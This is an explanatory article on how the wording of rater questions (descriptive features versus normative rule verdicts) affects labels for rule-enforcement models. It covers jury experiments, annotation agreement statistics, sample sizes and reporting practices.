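Labels derived from descriptive answers are consistent because the if-then logic always gives the same verdict for the same feature answers. A rater asked the normative question might excuse one badly groomed dog and not another. But the logic applies only after raters have answered, and they may still disagree about whether a terrier looks aggressive.

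Descriptive labels are easier to audit because the managers can tell a tenant which feature caused the verdict. Normative raters can also give reasons, and did in the 2023 experiment, but they may choose reasons to fit a verdict they have already reached.

Balagopalan and colleagues reject the "just the facts" approach, which asks raters narrow questions to leave less room for favoritism. A rater who dislikes someone's appearance can easily find a dress code violation, but has less freedom when asked only whether the person is wearing shorts. They argue that bias probably did not cause the 2023 gap, as noted earlier, and that factual predictions can be biased too. For example, COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, learned from records of who was arrested again, which depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest.

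The COMPAS example is the better argument because the 2023 results can't show which question is fairer when raters are biased. Balagopalan and colleagues would prefer to collect normative labels under conditions that limit bias, though they admit this costs much more than using existing records.

Rules differ in how much judgment they leave to the person applying them, so neither label is correct for every rule. A 20-kilogram weight limit leaves almost no judgment, so a rater who says a 30-kilogram dog complies has made a mistake. A ban on dogs that "appear aggressive" requires someone to judge what counts as aggressive.

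The owner of a rule can help decide which question raters should be asked. A developer could show the managers a sample of dogs that received different labels under the two questions, without revealing which question produced which label, and ask which labels they would stand by. The managers would also be answering a normative question and would have their own biases, but they at least have the authority to interpret their own code.

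### The comparison with juries

Balagopalan and colleagues support normative labels by pointing out that juries usually reach a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. American criminal juries normally return a general verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty". A special verdict would instead require jurors to confirm their findings on each element of the law before reaching a conclusion, according to Sood (2023) in *Reaching a Verdict*.

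Courts have a reason to prefer general verdicts. In *United States of America, Appellee, v. Francis P. Desmond, Appellant* (1982), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that asking a criminal jury separate factual questions may unduly restrict its "historical power to acquit". A jury can acquit someone even when the evidence proves every element of the crime, and such questions make that harder. On this view, the law deliberately leaves juries room for leniency.

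That doesn't mean general verdicts work better. Sood notes that nobody had tested the conventional belief that they protect defendants, and she argues that this belief is crumbling. *Fair Questions*, a law review article proposing changes to criminal verdicts, also argues that general verdicts create some problems and worsen others. Labels also have a different purpose from jury verdicts. A jury's power to acquit protects a defendant from the state, but a company that moderates comments has no similar reason to leave its verdicts unexplained.

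Balagopalan and colleagues also cite the U.S. Supreme Court, where the justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons. Since the court publishes those reasons, this example supports asking raters for a verdict and then an explanation, rather than a verdict alone.

### Jurors who estimated the facts first

A jury experiment mentioned earlier shows how a question about facts can affect a verdict. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, played a recorded homicide trial to 69 people on jury duty and 88 sociology students. About half gave a verdict and then estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act. The others made the estimate first. The table shows how many voted guilty before discussing the case with anyone.

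| | Verdict first | Likelihood first |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors | 51% of 37 | 38% of 32 |
| Students | 20% of 44 | 9% of 44 |

In the jury experiment, people who considered the facts first were more lenient. This need not conflict with the 2023 experiment, where the descriptive labels were harsher, because everyone in the jury experiment gave their own verdict instead of having one calculated from their answers. The samples were also small, and neither difference is statistically significant on its own by a standard test.

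The table shows that the difference in this study was about the same size before and after the group discussion. Balagopalan and colleagues, however, distinguish the study from their own partly because it concerned verdicts given after the discussion.

Simon and Mahan also report a survey that asked judges about a procedure very close to the descriptive route, in which jurors would estimate the likelihood that the defendant committed the act and the court would use those estimates to determine guilt. More than 90% of the judges preferred the existing system because they thought numbers cannot capture everything that matters to a verdict.

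The two systems could well have produced different verdicts. The median juror said they would convict only if the likelihood that the defendant committed the act was at least 8.6 out of 10. But jurors who estimated the likelihood first and then voted guilty gave an average estimate of only 6.8. A court that applied the 8.6 threshold to their estimates would have acquitted some defendants whom the jurors voted to convict.

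### Three sets of instructions for the same posts

A developer also has to decide how much guidance to give raters. Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of guidance by randomly assigning 60 raters to three groups of 20. All three groups labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but each group received different instructions.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
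|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance. The formula is

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

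P<sub>o</sub>, the observed agreement, is the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer, averaged over all posts. If 15 of 20 raters call a post hateful, 115 of the 190 possible pairs agree, or about 61%. P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement we would expect if raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

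Agreement was 73.9% in the group that gave personal views, but kappa is only 0.20. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, because one of the two labels was much more common than the other.

The detailed guidelines had a large effect, but the researchers detected none from the short definition. Raters given the short definition also disagreed about much the same posts as raters asked for their personal views, which suggests that both groups relied on their own opinions. The codes in the 2023 experiment were short too, so the normative raters probably had to use their own ideas of "large" and "obscene". A developer who wants raters to apply one policy consistently will need to give them more than a short statement of the rule.

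Röttger and colleagues did not test whether a feature question and a rule question give different labels. They asked no group whether a post broke a rule, and the two groups that answered the same question differed only in the guidance they received.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose the managers' guidelines say that any dog with visible teeth counts as aggressive. If twenty raters follow this rule and all label a photograph of a yawning Labrador aggressive, they agree perfectly but are wrong about the dog.

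Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, explain why the majority can be wrong even when the guideline is not at fault. If a comment insults a community, a rater from that community may recognize the insult when most others miss it. Her label will look like an outlier, though she knows more than the raters who disagree with her. Some items may have no correct label, because the task is unclear or because reasonable people who understand it still disagree.

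The meaning of a low kappa depends on the task. When raters give personal views, they may disagree because their views differ or because someone was careless, and Röttger and colleagues point out that kappa cannot distinguish between these causes. When raters follow guidelines, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear or incomplete. In that case, a high kappa shows that raters read the guidelines the same way, but not that the guidelines are right.

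Kappa also does not measure how severely raters judge. If every rater in Röttger and colleagues' experiment had swapped "hateful" and "not hateful", all three kappas would have been the same. Two questions could therefore produce equally high agreement but very different numbers of violations.

### Are both of Röttger's methods descriptive?

Balagopalan and colleagues class both of Röttger's methods, personal views and detailed guidelines, as descriptive under their own definition. This fits the experiment, in which no question mentioned a ban on hate speech.

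Balagopalan and colleagues' claim that the prescriptive paradigm does not include their normative condition is too broad. The main example that Röttger and colleagues give of prescriptive annotation is a social media company that needs labels based on its content policy. The company could give raters detailed guidelines and ask, "Does this post violate our policy?" That question would be both prescriptive and normative.

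### Choosing a question and testing it

The most useful starting point is the decision the label will serve. The table gives some examples for the apartment building and for AI.

| Purpose of the label | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Estimate how many tenants have large dogs | Descriptive |
| Enforce a 20-kilogram limit | Descriptive, using the dog's weight |
| Predict which dogs the managers would turn away | Normative, answered by the managers or people they have trained |
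| Enforce a written policy on AI answers | Normative, with detailed guidelines |
| Find out which dogs people would dislike living near | A question about personal opinion |

Even with a clear purpose, a developer should check how much the question matters before paying for thousands of labels. A small experiment could work like this:

1. Write down the decision, who has the authority to make it, and which label will be the standard. Do this before seeing any results, because it is tempting to choose the label that makes a model look better.
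2. Write both questions. Use the same words for the features and keep the layout as similar as possible, since layout alone can change labels by several percentage points.
3. Assign raters to the questions at random and have both groups label the same items. If possible, add a third group that repeats one of the questions, to show how far two groups differ when the question is the same.
4. Subtract the normative violation rate from the descriptive one and keep the sign. Do this for all the items together and for each type of item, because a positive gap for one type can hide a negative gap for another.
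5. Have the rule's owner review some of the items that received different labels.

The normative question should also state the real consequence of a violation. Fleisig and colleagues think raters in the 2023 experiment were considering possible consequences, such as someone being penalized for breaking a dress code. If they are right, raters who aren't told the consequence will imagine their own. Fleisig and colleagues also cite a survey in which more than two-thirds of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers believed that knowing the purpose of a confusing task would help them.

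### How many raters the test needs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a difference between violation rates of 30% and 38%, about the size of the gap for clothing and comments in 2023. A common standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If all the labels are independent, the number needed for each question is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

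where p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% chance. With rates of 0.30 and 0.38, this gives

n = 7.84 × 0.4456 / 0.0064 ≈ 546

Labels are independent only if each rater gives only one. Raters usually label many items, and a harsh rater is likely to be harsh about most of them. If each rater gives *m* labels and any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the developer should multiply the number of labels by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each question needs about 1,580 labels.

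| Labels per rater | Labels needed per question | Raters needed per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 546 | 546 |
| 20 | About 1,580 | About 80 |
| 200 | About 11,400 | About 57 |

It is usually better to recruit more raters and ask each for fewer labels. Asking each rater for 200 labels instead of 20 reduces the number of raters needed per question by about 23, but requires about seven times as many labels in total. With a correlation of 0.1, fewer than about 55 raters per question would not be enough, however many labels each rater gave.

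The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, which a developer can replace with an estimate from a pilot. Detecting a gap of 4 points instead of 8 would require about four times as many labels.

### Correcting labels that already exist

A developer who can't afford to replace a large set of descriptive labels may still be able to estimate the normative violation rate by collecting normative labels for a random subset and using them to correct the total. Different raters should label the subset, so that nobody tries to be consistent with their earlier answers.

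Suppose 40% of all the items are violations according to the descriptive labels. In the subset, normative raters agree that 70% of these are violations, and they also find violations in 5% of the items that the descriptive labels had passed. The estimated normative rate is

0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.31

The estimate is therefore 31%, and the descriptive-normative gap is 9 points. (These figures are invented.)

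The subset needs to be reasonably large. With 200 items, 80 of them descriptive violations, the 95% margin of error would be nearly 5 points in either direction. The subset must also resemble the items being corrected. Percentages from an apartment building with many large, gentle dogs might be badly wrong for a building where most violations involve grooming.

This method corrects the rate but not the labels on individual items. In a set of 1,000 items, the calculation implies that 120 of the 400 descriptive violations would pass under the normative question, and that 30 of the other 600 would fail. It does not identify which items these are, and a developer who wants to train a model on the labels needs to know.

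One partial solution is to collect normative labels for all 400 descriptive violations. This would find the 120 items that should pass, which are 80% of the mismatches, at 40% of the cost of relabeling everything. It would miss the other 30 mismatches, which are among the items that weren't relabeled.

The difference in questions may not have caused all the mismatches in the subset. Two groups of raters would disagree about some items even if both answered the descriptive question, especially if each item had only a few labels. Repeating the descriptive question on part of the subset would show how much of the 30% disagreement to expect without a change of question.

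### Recording which guideline applied

A label is more informative if it comes with the guideline that produced it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino et al., 2024) proposes a method in which annotators record only which guidelines apply to an item, without seeing the final categories. A fixed mapping then turns their answers into labels. This is very similar to asking raters a descriptive question.

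The researchers tried the method on 200 sentences from news articles, which annotators had to classify as subjective or objective using 12 guidelines. Two annotators chose the category directly, and two others chose guidelines. The pair that chose guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, while the other pair took about 60. Agreement on the final category was slightly lower for the pair that chose guidelines, but with only two people per method, the difference could easily be due to the individuals.

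The extra time revealed disagreements that the final labels would not have shown. The pair chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, but for 66 of these, both choices led to the same category. Similarly, two raters might both fail a terrier, one because of its matted coat and the other because of its bared teeth. If the managers later dropped the grooming rule, only the second rater's verdict would still be justified.

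If the normative label is the standard, it is better to ask raters for the verdict, then the guideline, and to treat the guideline as the rater's explanation, not as independent evidence about the item. Ruggeri and colleagues advise against asking for both because annotators might decide on a category first and then find a guideline to justify it. They also expect it to cost more. Their concern is reasonable, but hiding the rule produces descriptive labels, which may be harsher than the verdicts people would give. A developer could use the hidden-category method on a smaller sample to check whether people report the same features when they have no verdict to defend.

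This method may work poorly with language models. Ruggeri and colleagues found that three small open models identified sexism much less accurately when asked to choose guidelines for sexist comments than when asked for the category directly. Newer models may do better, but developers should test this before relying on it.

### Keeping judgment out of the feature list

A feature question meant to record a fact should avoid words that imply a judgment. In *NORA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to watch first-person videos of everyday situations and list visible facts, then reasons, then reasonable actions. When listing facts, the annotators had to avoid "thick" words such as "rude" and "irresponsible" whenever they could describe what they saw instead.

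For the pet code, "appears aggressive" could become "Are the dog's teeth visible?", "Are its ears flat?" and "Is it lunging?" For an AI answer, "Is it judgmental?" could become "Does it tell the user that they did something wrong?" These questions depend less on the rater's opinion of the dog or the answer.

Questions about simple features, such as whether a dog's teeth are visible, can also miss the point of a code that bars aggressive dogs. A yawning dog has visible teeth, and a dangerous dog may stand still. Somebody still has to decide which combinations of teeth, ears and posture count as aggression. Asking about features instead of aggression moves that decision from the rater to the person who writes the if-then logic, which makes it easier to inspect but not necessarily better.

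Asking more questions also gives raters more chances to answer yes by mistake. A developer who splits "aggressive" into five features should check how often raters make mistakes before treating a yes on any one feature as a violation.

If the rule depends on a judgment that nobody can reduce to visible features, asking a normative question is more honest. The guidelines can still describe teeth and posture as evidence to consider.

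### Publishing the question

These choices help other people only if they know what the raters were asked. A dataset entry of "aggressive: yes" doesn't show whether the raters had read a pet code or what they thought would happen to the dog.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined how researchers reported 2,667 annotation tasks in papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers described how they recruited annotators for about 90% of the tasks, but reported releasing the guidelines for only 34.1% and described training for 18.7%. These figures are approximate because a language model extracted the information, and even human readers often disagreed about whether guidelines were available. The figures may also be too high, because the study looked for papers that mentioned human annotation in the title or abstract.

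Balagopalan and colleagues want anyone who produces a dataset or model to publish the labeling prompts and state which normative uses the model is suitable for. If a model was trained on descriptive labels, they also want its documentation to describe the test data and warn that the model may do worse at judging violations. They suspect regulation may be necessary because developers have a strong incentive to use cheap existing labels.

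It would help to publish the whole task as the rater saw it, including the instructions, the answer options, the order of the questions and any stated consequence of a violation. For labels from language models, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, how the context was handled, and the sampling settings.

People who use a model often can't change how its developer collected the labels, but they can test it on normative labels from the setting where they plan to use it. Balagopalan and colleagues describe this as the simplest step available to users. For example, before letting software flag tenants whose dogs violate the building's code, an apartment manager could have a few trained people apply the code to photographs of the tenants' dogs and compare their judgments with the software's.
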